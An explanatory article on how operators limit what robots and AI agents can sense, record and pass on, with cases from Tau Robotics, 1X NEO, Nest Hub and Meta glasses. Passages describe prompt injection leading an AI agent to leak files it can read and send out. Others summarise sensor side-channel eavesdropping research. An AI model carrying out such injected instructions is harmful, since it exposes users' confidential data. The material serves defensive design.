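# How operators limit what AI systems and robots can see, hear, read and record

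## What is restricted, for whom, and at which point

An AI system's operator, the person or organisation that deploys it and sets its limits, often restricts what the system can perceive, keep or pass on. A household may switch off a robot's microphone or shut the robot out of a bedroom. A company may keep personnel files away from an AI office assistant, or run a model on a machine with no network connection. Some limits apply to robots and household devices, which gather data through cameras, microphones and other sensors. Others apply to AI agents, in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools such as e-mail or a file store. The limits differ in what they block, whom they protect and how hard they are to bypass, and one deployment can combine several.

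Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, runs such a deployment. *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Tau launched a home-cleaning service with humanoid robots in July 2026, for selected applicants, at $30 an hour. AI software and a remote operator, a person at another site, jointly control each robot. *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that by November Tau had completed only a couple hundred cleanings and had raised its price to $60 for a weekly visit with two robots, or $100 for a single visit. *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) still gives the old price in December but adds that Tau now serves Los Angeles too.

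KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* quotes Tau's website, and The Gadgeteer's *Tau’s $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* goes through the company's privacy policy and terms. Both accounts rest on Tau's own statements, and they agree on the main points. Cameras on the robot's head and both wrists record the whole visit, and customers cannot decline the recording. The microphones are off, so the remote operator can talk through a loudspeaker but cannot hear an answer. The robot stays out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer opts in, and the customer can mark any other room, area or object as off-limits. Tau does not blur faces. It trains its models on the footage as recorded and tells customers that there is "no separate, sanitized copy".

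The company openly gives the recording as a reason for its low price. Such footage has market value, and robotics companies spend more than $100 million a year on real-world training data, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*.

### Five things a limit can stop

A limit on an AI system can stop sensing, recording, transmission, inference or use. Tau treats each of them differently.

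Sensing means converting light, sound or distance into a signal. Tau's robot senses no speech when its microphones are off. Keeping the robot out of a bedroom also stops sensing there, at least while the door is shut and the cameras can't see in from the hallway.

Recording means saving the signal. A remote operator needs a live picture to steer but doesn't need a saved copy, so Tau could in principle clean a kitchen without keeping any video. It keeps the video to train models, and also to document the job and look into complaints.

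Transmission moves data off the device. Tau cannot avoid it while the person controlling the robot is in another building, but other household robots can. Matic Robots' *Privacy Policy*, which covers a cleaning robot with no remote operator, states that all processing happens on the robot and that the company collects no video or audio unless a customer explicitly authorises it during a support case.

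Inference means drawing a conclusion from data, such as whose face appears in a frame. Tau promises not to run facial recognition, build face templates or match faces between visits, but it remains technically able to do all three for as long as it holds the archive of unblurred footage.

Use is what people or models do with the data afterwards. Tau gives its engineers, and contractors who help store and process data, access to footage. Supervisors and support staff get access when a complaint or a safety problem comes up. Tau says it does not sell customers' personal information. Training a model is also a use, and it is Tau's main one.

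A customer who hears only that "the microphones are off" therefore knows a good deal about sound and nothing about images.

### From the camera to the training set

Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, warned in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* that the robots' cameras could capture receipts and bills. For example, Tau's robot could record an electricity bill while wiping the kitchen counter around it.

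The earliest way to restrict data is to hide things before a camera can record them. A reporter who booked a visit for MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) put away her mail and taped printer paper over photographs of herself. The camera can't record what is hidden, so no later restrictions are needed for it.

If the bill stays on the counter, the camera captures it in a frame that is stored briefly in the robot's memory. Software could blur the text at this point, before anything leaves the home. Tau's training footage is not blurred this way.

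The frame then goes to the remote operator, who wears virtual-reality goggles showing the view from the robot's cameras, according to CBS News. The Gadgeteer reports that the live feed reaches only an operator station inside Tau's facility. That limits how many people can watch, but the operator can still read the bill. Software may also process the frame, since Tau says the robot already vacuums and mops without human help.

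At the storage stage, Tau logs the video with depth and spatial data, telemetry and every motion command the remote operator sends. Pebblebed's *Tau Robotics*, an investor's profile of the company, also lists joint positions, forces and the robot's balance. The live feed stays inside the facility, but staff can access stored video remotely. Tau keeps the footage indefinitely unless the customer asks for deletion. It also creates a service record of what the robot cleaned, how long this took and what went wrong, and keeps it for seven years. This record is a derived representation, meaning a product computed or compiled from raw sensor data.

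Workers at a labelling vendor may then see the frame through view-only access. Such workers typically describe images so that a model can learn from them. Finally, the frame joins the telemetry and the remote operator's commands in a training set for a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A deletion request made after training stops Tau from using the footage again but does not change the model.

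An early limit covers every later stage, while a late one leaves copies at each stage the data has already passed. This is a reason to set limits early, but early limits can also remove information the machine needs for its work. A robot can clean a counter if the bill has been put away in a drawer, but not if its cameras are covered. Alex Koch, Tau's chief executive, told CBS News that he expects to phase out the remote technicians around 2028 or 2029. If that happens, the technical reason for sending live video out of the home may weaken, but the commercial reason for collecting it could remain just as strong.

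For an AI agent, the path starts with a file, a message or a web page instead of a camera lens. Software places the text in the model's input. The model then issues a command to a tool, such as one that sends e-mail, and the provider's servers may log both the text and the command. Denying access to the file keeps its text from reaching the model. Requiring a person to approve each outgoing e-mail restricts only transmission, after the model has processed the text.

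### Whom a limit protects, and from what

Privacy is the most familiar purpose, and it concerns bystanders as well as customers. A bystander is someone a system may sense who neither owns it nor chose to use it. Tau's customer accepts the terms, but Tau also stores unblurred the faces of visiting friends or flatmates who may not have accepted them. The terms also require an adult to be at home for the entire visit, which makes the cameras more likely to film somebody. Erin Relford, a privacy engineer at Google, argues in an opinion piece for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that robots in shared spaces should use lights or sounds to show whether their cameras and microphones are active, and that notices should be posted at the entrances. These measures do not stop data collection by themselves, but they let bystanders leave, which is easier in a public park than at home.

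Protecting an organisation's confidential information calls for other limits, because the sensitive material is different. Tau also cleans offices, and footage from a law firm might show a client's name on a whiteboard, which would stay legible even if every face were blurred. Industrial users have a similar concern about plant layouts and equipment. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice*, which covers the company's four-legged robot, describes performance data that the robot collects and the customer may send to the manufacturer. Factory managers will probably care more about what those files contain and who decides to send them than about whether an employee's face appears.

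Operators also restrict systems because they may not work as intended. Software can have faults, an intruder can take over an account, and an AI agent can be misled by prompt injection, which is text placed in material the agent reads to make it follow someone else's instructions. When CBS News asked about security, Koch answered that Tau has "full control" over the data it collects, since the cameras, networking and computers are its own. This addresses concerns about outside suppliers, but not how much footage an intruder could reach, which grows with every visit if the archive has no expiry date. For an agent, it is often useful to limit combinations of abilities. An agent that can both open personnel files and send mail outside the company can leak those files if an attacker tricks it. Removing either ability prevents it from leaking them this way.

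These purposes can conflict when deciding what records to keep. A company wants a long, complete log of what an agent opened and sent so it can find out whether an attacker has manipulated the agent. But the log also contains confidential text and shows what employees asked for, so a shorter log would better protect privacy. Tau's customers face a similar problem at home. During one visit that Newsroom America describes, the robot knocked over items and left taps dripping. A household that has its footage deleted immediately protects its privacy but may lose the best evidence of how something broke.

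### Three principles for setting limits

Data minimisation is the principle of collecting and keeping only the data that a stated purpose needs. Article 5 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of processing. Article 25 requires organisations to design their systems to follow this principle and, by default, to limit how much data they collect, how extensively they process it, how long they store it and how many people can access it.

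Under Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice*, the cabin camera stays off by default during a ride. It turns on only if the rider requests support, the car needs to check occupancy or an emergency calls for assistance, and a green indicator shows when it is active. For early-access riders, however, Tesla also collects cabin camera analytics and sound detection data by default to support product testing and research.

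The weak point of the data minimisation principle is that the operator defines the purpose that determines which data is necessary. If Tau's only purpose were to clean a kitchen, keeping unblurred video indefinitely would be hard to justify. Once the purpose includes training a general household robot, Tau can call the video necessary. Article 5 of the GDPR sets some limits by also requiring purposes to be specific, explicit and legitimate, but the regulation probably does not apply to a service that operates only in California.

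Least privilege is a principle from computer security. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. The view-only access of Tau's labelling vendor applies this principle, since the vendor needs to see a frame to label it but does not need to alter or export it. Unlike data minimisation, least privilege can limit what each party can do with the archive without reducing the amount of data in it. It is especially useful against faults and intrusions, because an attacker who takes over a narrow account gains only that account's powers, but it does not prevent a labeller from photographing the screen.

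The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out her account of privacy in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and developed it in later work. On this account, a flow of information is appropriate when it follows the norms of the setting in which the person gave the information. A description of a flow must name the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms on which it moves. A human cleaner may notice the electricity bill on the counter, and most people accept this on the understanding that the cleaner will not copy it. When Tau's robot cleans the same home, with the same bill on the counter, the recipients include a remote operator, engineers and a labelling vendor. The terms include a perpetual, worldwide, royalty-free licence to the footage, and the licence continues after the customer's account is closed.

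The customer's agreement to those terms is a fair answer to concerns about the customer's own bill, but a weaker one for a letter on the same counter that concerns somebody else. A harder problem is that robot cleaning is too new to have settled norms. Koch told MarketWatch that many people would never want a camera in the house, while many others have no privacy concerns, and the reporter who had covered her photographs later wondered whether she had been too cautious. Nissenbaum's approach gives some weight to the older norm and requires a justification for departing from it. Reasonable customers will differ on how strong that justification should be for a cheap cleaning.

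### What holds a limit in place

The principles help an operator decide what to restrict. Whether the restriction holds depends on how it is enforced, which can be by physical means, code, contract or instruction.

A physical limit is one that no software command can undo, such as shutting a device in a drawer or using a hardware disconnect, a switch that cuts a sensor's power or signal. A limit in code holds until a bug, a wrong setting, an update or someone with sufficient access changes the software's behaviour. A contractual limit, which here includes published privacy promises, leaves the forbidden act possible but attaches consequences to it if someone finds out. An instruction tells a person or a model what to avoid, and it works if the recipient understands, remembers and follows it.

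"The bedroom is off-limits" could refer to a locked door, a boundary that the software stops the robot from crossing, a clause in the terms of service, or a note to the person steering the robot. Tau's arrangements are sorted into these four types below.

| Limit | What it stops | What holds it in place |
|---|---|---|
| Mail in a drawer, paper over photographs | Sensing | Physics, arranged by the customer |
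| Microphones off | Sensing of sound | Physics or code; neither KTVU nor The Gadgeteer reports which |
| Excluded rooms, areas and objects | Sensing | Instruction to the remote operator, backed by Tau's promise |
| Live feed only inside Tau's facility | Transmission | Contract, probably with code behind it |
| No facial recognition | Inference | Contract |
| View-only access for the labelling vendor | Use | Code if Tau's system blocks copying, otherwise contract |
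| Deletion on request | Continued storage and future use | Contract |

It is unclear whether Tau has cut the wires to the microphones or only muted them in software, and the two look the same to someone in the room. The difference matters if an intruder takes control of the robot's computer. If the wires are cut, the intruder gets no sound. A software mute tells the software to ignore or stop a sensor that remains electrically connected, so the intruder might be able to turn the sound back on.

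The room limits are weaker than the booking options may suggest. Tau gives the customer's exclusions to the remote operator before the visit and says the operator does not take the robot into those areas. KTVU and The Gadgeteer mention no software that would keep the robot out of them. This may be enough for ordinary privacy, since a trained person will mostly follow a short list. It offers little protection if someone hijacks the robot, because the hijacker can ignore the list. A written instruction telling an AI agent to leave a folder alone is weaker still, because the same model has to follow the instruction and resist the attack, and a successful attack can make it fail at both.

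## Switching off, covering or leaving out sensors

An operator can leave a camera or microphone out of a machine, cut its power or signal with a switch, cover it, mute it in firmware, withdraw the operating-system permission to use it or turn it off in an app's settings. Firmware is software stored inside a component, such as the chip that controls a camera, and it runs beneath the operating system. The table below ranks these methods from strongest to weakest, based mainly on how much software has to work as intended for the sensor to stay off.

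| Method | What it stops | Who can reverse it | How a user can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sensor fitted | All direct sensing of that kind | Someone who adds a part | Read the parts list or open the device |
| Switch that cuts power or signal | Every sensor on that circuit | Someone who can touch the switch | Try the sensor; only an inspection of the circuit shows what the switch cuts |
| Physical shutter | Pictures, but not sound | Someone who can touch the shutter | Look at the lens |
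| Firmware mute | The signal leaving the component | Anyone able to change the firmware, including the manufacturer | Try the sensor, which proves little |
| Operating-system permission | One app's access to the sensor | The user, an administrator or an intruder who controls the system | Read the settings screen, which the same system produces |
| App setting | Whatever the developer has decided | The developer or anyone with access to the account | Read the app's own display |

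A switch can protect more than a shutter because it can stop sound as well as pictures, but a shutter is easier to check. Anyone in the room can see that a shutter covers the lens, but they can't tell by looking at a switch whether it disconnects the sensor or only sends a processor a request to turn it off. A flatmate can undo either one by flipping the switch back or opening the shutter.

### Leaving the sensor out

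Kadem (2026), in *Perception Is All You Need*, argues for a social robot with no sensors. A robot with a camera can comply with privacy law but could still be used for surveillance if an update changes its software, an intruder compromises its firmware or a company rewrites its data policy.

Kadem's alternative is a cardboard robot for children that costs less than one Canadian dollar and has no camera, microphone or motor. Earlier research suggests that a robot that follows a child's gaze improves attention and learning, but the most widely used research robots cost over $30,000 and need sensors to find the child's face. The cardboard robot uses an optical illusion instead. Each eye is a paper cone that curves inward, with a pupil painted at the deepest point. People expect faces to bulge outward so strongly that they see the hollow eye as a normal one, and it seems to turn as they walk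 past.

The robot has nothing to record with, so the privacy claim is very secure. The robot's usefulness is much less certain. Kadem leaves tests with children to future work and expects the illusion to weaken within half a metre and perhaps among the youngest children. In the closest earlier experiment, adults rated a robot with hollow eyes as warmer and more attentive, but that robot had a mechanism that switched its eyes between hollow and bulging.

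The design also relies on an adult to perceive what the robot can't. Kadem suggests that a parent or teacher play recorded stories through a speaker inside the robot and pause them when the child's attention drifts. The speaker has no microphone, but it connects by Bluetooth, so the stories will probably come from a phone that has a microphone and a camera. This approach can't work for a robot that has to find things itself, such as a mug on a counter.

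When a task needs some perception, a designer can choose a sensor that reveals less. In *Exploring interactive capabilities for home robots via medium fidelity prototyping* (2017), Cooney, Pashami and colleagues built a small robot that sits on a person's lap and detects breath with a gas sensor. When someone leans in, it tilts its head up after an average of 6.7 seconds. Seven people tried it and rated how private they would feel at home with different sensors. The breath sensor scored 4.6 out of 5, a microphone 3.1 and a camera 1.9. All seven came from one university, so their ratings are weak evidence about the wider public. A sensor that feels private can also still reveal whether anyone is at home.

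### Switches and shutters

Google's Nest Hub Max is a smart display with a camera, microphones and a voice assistant. A switch on its back turns off the camera and microphones together, and an orange light on the front shows that they are off. According to Google, the switch "cannot be accessed remotely" and leaves these sensors "completely inoperable" until someone slides it back. Google does not specify whether the switch cuts the power, cuts the signal or tells a chip to do so, although its description suggests a hardware disconnect. A buyer would need an engineer to take the device apart to find out.

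The switch controls the camera and microphones together, so someone who wants the assistant to answer questions without a working camera in the kitchen has to leave the switch on and turn off the camera from the screen. The microphones then keep working, and the screen shows that the camera is off. However, Google does not say that this setting is impossible to change remotely, so it is probably a weaker control than the switch. A separate switch for each sensor would avoid the problem but require extra parts.

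A combined switch would be even less convenient on a mobile robot. A smart display can still show a recipe with its camera off, but a robot that navigates by camera has to stop or it may become unsafe. Its owner would have to leave the camera on whenever the robot moves around the home, which is when it can see the most. Microphones are easier to give up if the robot doesn't need voice commands, and Tau's cleaning robots already work without them.

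A shutter blocks a camera's view regardless of how its circuits work. The camera may keep running, but it records only darkness. Tape over the lens has the same effect. A motorised shutter ranks lower if software controls when it opens. Sound is harder to block, because a sensitive microphone can still pick up speech through a cover.

### Mutes, permissions and settings

The remaining methods are all software mutes. A firmware mute blocks the signal inside the component, before the operating system receives anything. It can therefore keep working even when an app misbehaves, but anyone who can replace the firmware can remove the mute.

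An operating-system permission works one layer higher. When an app requests camera access, the operating system checks whether the user has allowed it, then either passes on the images or blocks them. This works fairly well on phones, where one company usually writes the operating system and many others write the apps. But a household robot may run only its manufacturer's software, and then a permission screen gives little protection from the manufacturer, which writes both the permission check and the program being checked.

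An app setting works only if the app enforces it. "Camera off" might mean that the app stops saving video but keeps the live feed, or that it stops uploading video but keeps a copy on the device. The developer can change what the setting does with an update, and someone who breaks into the account may be able to turn the camera back on remotely.

Users have trouble checking whether any of these methods is working. If someone mutes a voice assistant, says its wake word and gets no answer, the microphone could still be recording. A technically skilled user could watch the network for uploads, but encryption would hide their content, and the device could store audio and send it later.

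### What an indicator light can prove

An indicator light is meant to show whether a sensor is on without further checks, but its reliability depends on its wiring. If the light and the sensor share a power supply, no command can run the sensor without also powering the light. If software controls the light separately, a bug or an intruder can keep it off while the sensor records. Even with shared power, someone can cover the light, or it might burn out. If it burns out, the sensor should fail closed, meaning that it stops sensing when the safeguard breaks.

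To make the camera light on its early MacBooks reliable, Apple designed a "hardware interlock" between the light and the camera sensor, according to AppleInsider's *Researchers find way to activate iSight cameras without alerting users*. *iSeeYou* (Brocker and Checkoway, 2014) showed that software could still capture video on some of these computers with the light off. The affected machines included the iMac G5 and early Intel-based Macs until roughly 2008, according to Graham Cluley's *Webcam spying without turning on the LED?*, so the finding is now mainly historical. The security researcher Charlie Miller thought newer models might also be vulnerable, given enough work, but he had not demonstrated it. This is a good reason to trust an independent test of a light more than the manufacturer's description of it.

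Smart glasses raise a different problem, because their recording light mainly serves bystanders, who cannot inspect the device. Meta's *Privacy, built in every pair* describes a white light that blinks when the wearer takes a photo or video "for your gallery". If the glasses detect that someone has covered or damaged the light, they disable the camera. This fail-closed design addresses a weakness of relying only on shared wiring between the light and camera, which would let someone cover the light and keep recording.

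Biometric Update's *Meta’s smart glasses privacy defense falters* reported in September 2026 that Meta had disabled photo and video functions on thousands of glasses after detecting tampering. Alex Himel, Meta's vice president of wearables, estimated that wearers had tampered with fewer than 0.1% of the glasses sold, and called the effort to stop them a "cat and mouse game". The estimate presumably excludes tampering that Meta failed to detect.

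A larger gap remains even when nobody tampers with the light. On newer models, it stays off when the wearer asks the AI to identify something in view, as Biometric Update found in the FAQs of Ray-Ban, a brand Meta uses for some of the glasses. The camera still takes an image, but Meta distinguishes images that the AI uses from content that the wearer saves, and the light signals only the saving. Meta also says that it automatically blurs faces and licence plates in the images the AI uses. Blurring may well reduce the harm to bystanders, but when the light is off they still can't tell whether the glasses are idle or sending a picture of them to an AI model, and they are likely to assume that the camera is off.

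Biometric Update's *AI glasses reveal widening gap between Meta’s privacy safeguards and AI ambitions* cites a July 2026 Financial Times report on an internal prototype of Meta glasses. The prototype would collect audio continuously and take photos every few seconds, possibly without turning on the recording light. Meta has not announced plans to release it. The company has rejected an audible warning, arguing that a sound loud enough to alert everyone nearby would be impractical.

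Even a light that works as designed may not inform people. Fortune (2026) reports criticism that some people don't know what the blinking means or can't see it well in daylight. Meta responds that it tested the brightness for daytime use, but that doesn't address whether people understand the blinking.

Google promises that the Nest Hub Max will show a green light whenever its camera sends video to Google. The light shows people in the room when video is being sent, but not whether the device is processing images without sending them.

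### Which signals people believe

A robot can move and sometimes handle objects, so it has more ways than smart glasses do to show that a sensor is off. Windl, Leusmann and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Communication Patterns for Domestic Robots*, studied which of these signals people find convincing.

The study began with an online survey of 90 people, who rated their privacy concerns about 12 imaginary home assistants. The assistants differed in how freely they could move and in whether they could turn or handle objects. Concern rose with both, and movement had the larger effect. Respondents felt they could keep a stationary device away from private activities, but one wrote that if a robot could change floors, there would be "no safe place in the house".

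The researchers then held three focus groups with 22 participants, who sketched ways for a robot to show that its camera, microphone or internet connection was off. This produced 86 signals. In 33 of them, the robot tries to physically prevent the function, for example by covering its lens. In the other 53, it only communicates that the function is off, for example with a light, a gesture or a spoken message. The researchers had first shown participants the camera shutter on Amazon's Echo Show and the mute button on its Echo speaker, which may have steered them towards similar ideas.

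Finally, 1,720 people each read a short description of one signal and rated it on scales from 0 to 100. The table gives their average ratings for how well each signal protected their privacy and how much they trusted that the function was really off.

| What the robot does | Privacy | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Covers its camera | 80.5 | 62.8 |
| Removes its microphone's cable | 76.0 | 69.3 |
| Detaches its microphone | 74.8 | 65.7 |
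| Crosses its arms to signal that the internet is off | 72.7 | 62.8 |
| Uses a physical switch for the camera | 72.2 | 66.4 |
| Uses a light to signal that the microphone is off | 54.4 | 50.4 |
| Uses a physical switch for the microphone | 50.8 | 49.8 |
| Covers its microphone | 50.4 | 42.0 |
| Uses a light to signal that the camera is off | 43.6 | 40.0 |
| Parks against a pillow to block the microphone | 15.0 | 14.8 |
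| Faces the wall to block the microphone | 14.4 | 14.3 |

Of the 86 signals, covering the camera scored highest for privacy, followed by removing the microphone's cable and detaching the microphone. Across all the ratings, including how understandable or disturbing a signal was, eight of the ten best signals were physical measures. The other two were crossed arms for the internet connection and a hand gesture for the microphone.

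Each signal received only about 20 ratings, and these varied so widely that chance could easily produce a gap of ten points between two scores. Chance might partly explain why a switch seemed so much more protective for a camera than for a microphone. The 37-point gap between a camera cover and a camera light is much harder to attribute to chance.

The scores also measure what people believe a signal does, which can differ from what it actually does. Removing a memory card to disable the camera, microphone and internet connection scored 73.6 for privacy, although a robot can stream live video without saving it to a card. Locking the robot's rotation scored 66.6 when the description claimed that this prevented the camera from recording, but 23.8 when the lock was described only as a signal that the camera was off. A camera that cannot turn can still film whatever is in front of it, so the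 first description may have reassured people more than the action warranted. Participants never saw a robot perform the signals.

The focus groups help explain why physical measures did well. Participants pointed out that a light requires trust in the manufacturer, while a physical barrier can work without it. But a barrier is less secure if the robot controls it. If a robot covers its lens with its own arm, an intruder who takes over the software that moves the arm could uncover the lens. A robot with hands might even be able to slide back a switch on its own body. Some participants therefore wanted to hide detached sensors from the robot, or shut the robot in a box that a person locks from outside.

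Physical measures are also inconvenient when the robot has work to do. Participants noted that a robot with its camera, microphone and internet connection disabled would be difficult to restart. They also saw a use for weaker signals, such as a sound that can indicate the state of a robot under the couch, where nobody can see a light or a shutter.

### When another sensor picks up sound

Removing a robot's microphone does not always stop the robot from picking up sound. Speech and music make nearby objects vibrate slightly, and a sensor built for another purpose may detect the vibrations.

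In *Spying with Your Robot Vacuum Cleaner*, Sami, Dai and colleagues (2020) tested whether lidar, a laser sensor that many robot vacuums use to measure distances and map rooms, could pick up sound. They played recordings near household objects and analysed the lidar data from a Xiaomi Roborock vacuum. Their system identified spoken digits with 91% accuracy, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten digits. It also distinguished the opening music of ten news programmes with about 90% accuracy, and knowing which programme is on might hint at a household's political views. It was less accurate, at 67.5%, in identifying which of ten people was speaking.

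The conditions favoured the attack. In the main digit test, a loudspeaker played speech at 70 decibels, 20 centimetres from a bin with a plastic bag, and the researchers had already trained the system on the target's voice. Accuracy fell to 57% without a subwoofer. It ranged from 48% to 92% depending on which object was near the loudspeaker. A real attacker would first have to take over the vacuum.

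The system could only choose from a fixed list, so it could not have transcribed a conversation. Digits can still be sensitive, for example when a caller reads out a card number over a computer's loudspeaker. At 91% accuracy per digit, the system would get all 16 digits of a card right about 22% of the time if errors are independent.

Later studies found that other sensors can pick up speech too. *Who Speaks What from Afar* (2025) reviews attacks that use motion sensors, cameras and lidar, and presents one that uses radar. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *We Can Hear You with mmWave Radar!*, reconstructed intelligible speech from a loudspeaker, even through walls and without prior knowledge of the speaker. These results make the general risk more credible, but they don't show how much a particular household robot could pick up. Researchers also sometimes choose ideal conditions on purpose,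 as Walker and Saxena (2023) did in *Laser Meager Listener*, where they used high-precision laser instruments to measure the best success rates an eavesdropper could hope for.

Information can also leak from the robot to other devices. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security and privacy in robots that run on large AI models, describes an attack in which nearby smartphones record the sounds of a robot's movements. The recordings can be used to reconstruct what the robot is doing, which could reveal an industrial routine or a surgical procedure. Disabling the robot's own sensors would not prevent this.

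To protect against the lidar attack, Sami and colleagues propose a hardware interlock that software cannot override, which would stop the laser from operating in the way the attack requires. They also recommend that manufacturers provide less detailed data about the reflected light. Neither change should prevent a vacuum from measuring distances.

An active microphone is much easier to eavesdrop through than a lidar sensor, so for most households, turning off the robot's microphone probably removes most of the eavesdropping risk. A law firm discussing a confidential case may face more capable attackers and need to consider every sensor on the robot. Keeping the robot out of the room during the discussion may be simpler.

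## Limiting where and when a system senses

A robot kept out of one room can still use its sensors in the rest of the home. Limits based on time, trigger words or consent similarly allow sensing on some occasions and forbid it on others. A person or system must judge where the robot is, what time it is, what someone has just said or whether everyone has agreed, and the limit fails when that judgement is wrong.

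### How a robot keeps to a map

A robot needs a map and an estimate of its own position before software can keep it out of a room. Many robots get both through simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), in which the robot builds the map as it moves. It uses the motion of its wheels or legs to estimate how far it has travelled, then predicts what its sensors should detect from its new position. If a wall appears slightly to the left of where the robot predicted, the robot corrects its position estimate.

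The owner then draws a no-go zone on the map, marking an area that the robot or its remote operator is not supposed to enter. In a typical design, the software divides the map into small squares and treats those inside the zone as walls. A route planner such as A*, a widely used search algorithm, looks for the shortest path across the remaining squares. The software has to keep checking for blocked squares as the robot moves, because the robot may swerve around a dog or a remote operator may steer it off the planned route.

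A household robot's map is itself sensitive. Amazon says its household robot, Astro, needs a map to navigate and sends mapping data from its navigation sensors to the cloud. Owners can add out-of-bounds zones in an app. The map contains no images or video, according to Amazon, but it shows the layout of the home, and anyone who sees a zone drawn around one room might infer that the household considers it private. A robot may also have to explore a room before the owner can mark it out of bounds.

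The check uses the robot's estimated position, which can differ from its true position. If the estimate is off by 20 centimetres, the robot can be 20 centimetres inside the zone while the app shows it at the edge. An error in direction causes a larger position error at greater distances. If the robot's map is rotated by 3 degrees, a doorway 8 metres away is about 42 centimetres from where the software expects it (8 × sin 3°), or roughly half the width of the door.

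A designer can add a safety margin around the zone, but homes don't have much spare floor. In a hallway 90 centimetres wide, a 30-centimetre margin in front of the bedroom door leaves 60 centimetres, which may be too narrow for a large robot.

If someone rearranges the furniture or carries the robot to another room, the robot may also match what it senses to the wrong part of the map. Zones usually have fixed coordinates, so when a household moves a desk covered in tax papers to the other side of the study, the zone stays where the desk used to be and no longer covers the papers.

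Even with perfect positioning, a robot outside a bedroom can still see into it. A camera centred on an open doorway of width *w* at a distance *d* can see a strip of width *w*(*d* + *x*)/*d* at a depth *x* beyond the doorway, as long as its lens is wide enough and nothing is in the way. If the doorway is 80 centimetres wide and the far wall is 3 metres inside the room, a robot 4 metres from the doorway sees 1.4 metres of that wall. From 1 metre away it sees 3.2 metres, which may be most of the bedroom. Closing the door is more reliable than using software to block the view. Software could keep the robot out of every square of the hallway with a view through the door, or stop the camera there, but the robot might then be unable to reach the kitchen.

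Some planners try to reduce exposure without banning an area outright. *PANav* (Yu, Kasaei and Cao, 2024) uses the A* search algorithm to generate possible routes through a building. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, then receives the layout and the instruction and chooses the route it judges best for privacy. The researchers tested the method on scans of indoor spaces and on a robot in real offices. They aimed partly to keep the robot's own errand private, for example when it carries a sensitive object past crowded desks.

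A model's preference for discreet routes can help where nobody has drawn any zones, but it is weaker than a prohibition because the model may misjudge which area is private, or the only route may lead past it. It would be safer to block the forbidden areas first and let the model choose only among the remaining routes.

*SoK* places SLAM and A* in an older generation of robotics and describes newer vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. If such a model steers the robot without producing a route, there is no route to check in advance, so the designer needs a separate program that tracks the robot's position and stops it at the boundary. Telling the model to avoid the bedroom would work only if the model followed the instruction, just as the list of excluded rooms that Tau gives its remote operators works only if they follow it.

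### What 1X announced for NEO, and what has shipped

The robotics company 1X combines limits on place and time in NEO, a two-legged household robot that costs $20,000. The limits matter because a remote operator can look through NEO's cameras. In a Wall Street Journal test, NEO performed none of its tasks autonomously (Merritt, 2025, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*).

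*NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), 1X's launch post of October 2025, described sessions in which a "1X Expert" guides the robot through an unfamiliar chore at a time the owner schedules. The Jerusalem Post reported that owners would use an app to set when a remote operator can take control and for which tasks. It said they could also define no-go zones, have people blurred in the operator's view and block any control they had not approved. The launch post did not mention no-go zones or blurring.

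Accounts differ on how firm these controls are. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* said only that NEO could "potentially" blur people. Ynetnews' *NEO* described the no-go zones as places the robot will not enter under remote control, which leaves open whether it may go there on its own. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article from 2026, stated that NEO won't enter them at all, so it can't clean a bathroom the owner has closed off. A household worried only about strangers would prefer zones that apply just to remote control, while one worried about footage of any kind would need zones the robot never enters.

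SMARTmania also gives the clearest description of owner approval. Even for a scheduled session, the owner must admit the remote operator by voice or phone, and lights around the robot's ears change colour for as long as the operator is connected. Requiring approval each time protects better than permitted hours alone, because an owner who sets a schedule on Monday may not know that a friend will visit on Thursday.

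The owner gives the approval, but the person at home may be a flatmate. NEO's launch post suggests scheduling chores and coming back to a cleaner home, so an owner might approve a session by phone from the office. The ear lights then inform only people who are in the room and know what the colours mean. SMARTmania does not report whether the robot checks whose voice gives the approval.

Owners, like remote employees, can look through 1X's NEO robot. According to the product page, owners can steer it "from anywhere in the world" with an app and a virtual-reality headset. This lets an owner check whether the back door is locked, but it could also let one member of a household watch another, and someone who stole the owner's login might gain the same view. The Jerusalem Post reported that Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, acknowledged to the Wall Street Journal that some risk of a security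 breach always remains.

NEO's remote operators probably receive more information than Tau's do. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that the 1X employee can hear as well as see through the robot, so blurring a person's image would not hide their phone call. The cameras have wide-angle fisheye lenses at about adult eye height, so they could show much of a bedroom through an open door.

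An owner who never approves a remote session keeps human operators out, but some data may still leave the home. When NEO works on its own, it sometimes sends sensor data to 1X's servers to complete a task, according to SMARTmania, although the company says it does not store this data. 1X also records remote sessions so the robot can learn, as Eduardo Sandoval, a robotics researcher at UNSW Sydney, explained in BOOM's *What The Rise Of Home Humanoid Robots Means For Privacy* (2026).

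The company has been unclear about whether owners can refuse that use. Børnich told the Wall Street Journal that 1X needs owners' data to improve the product, and that anyone who buys NEO in 2026 is "okay with that social contract". Yet the company's FAQ, quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025), says owners "can always opt out" of helping to improve the robot. The two statements are compatible if Børnich was describing the customers he expects, but some coverage presented data sharing as a condition of purchase. As with Tau's footage, a later request doesn't undo training that has already happened, so opting out works best before the first session.

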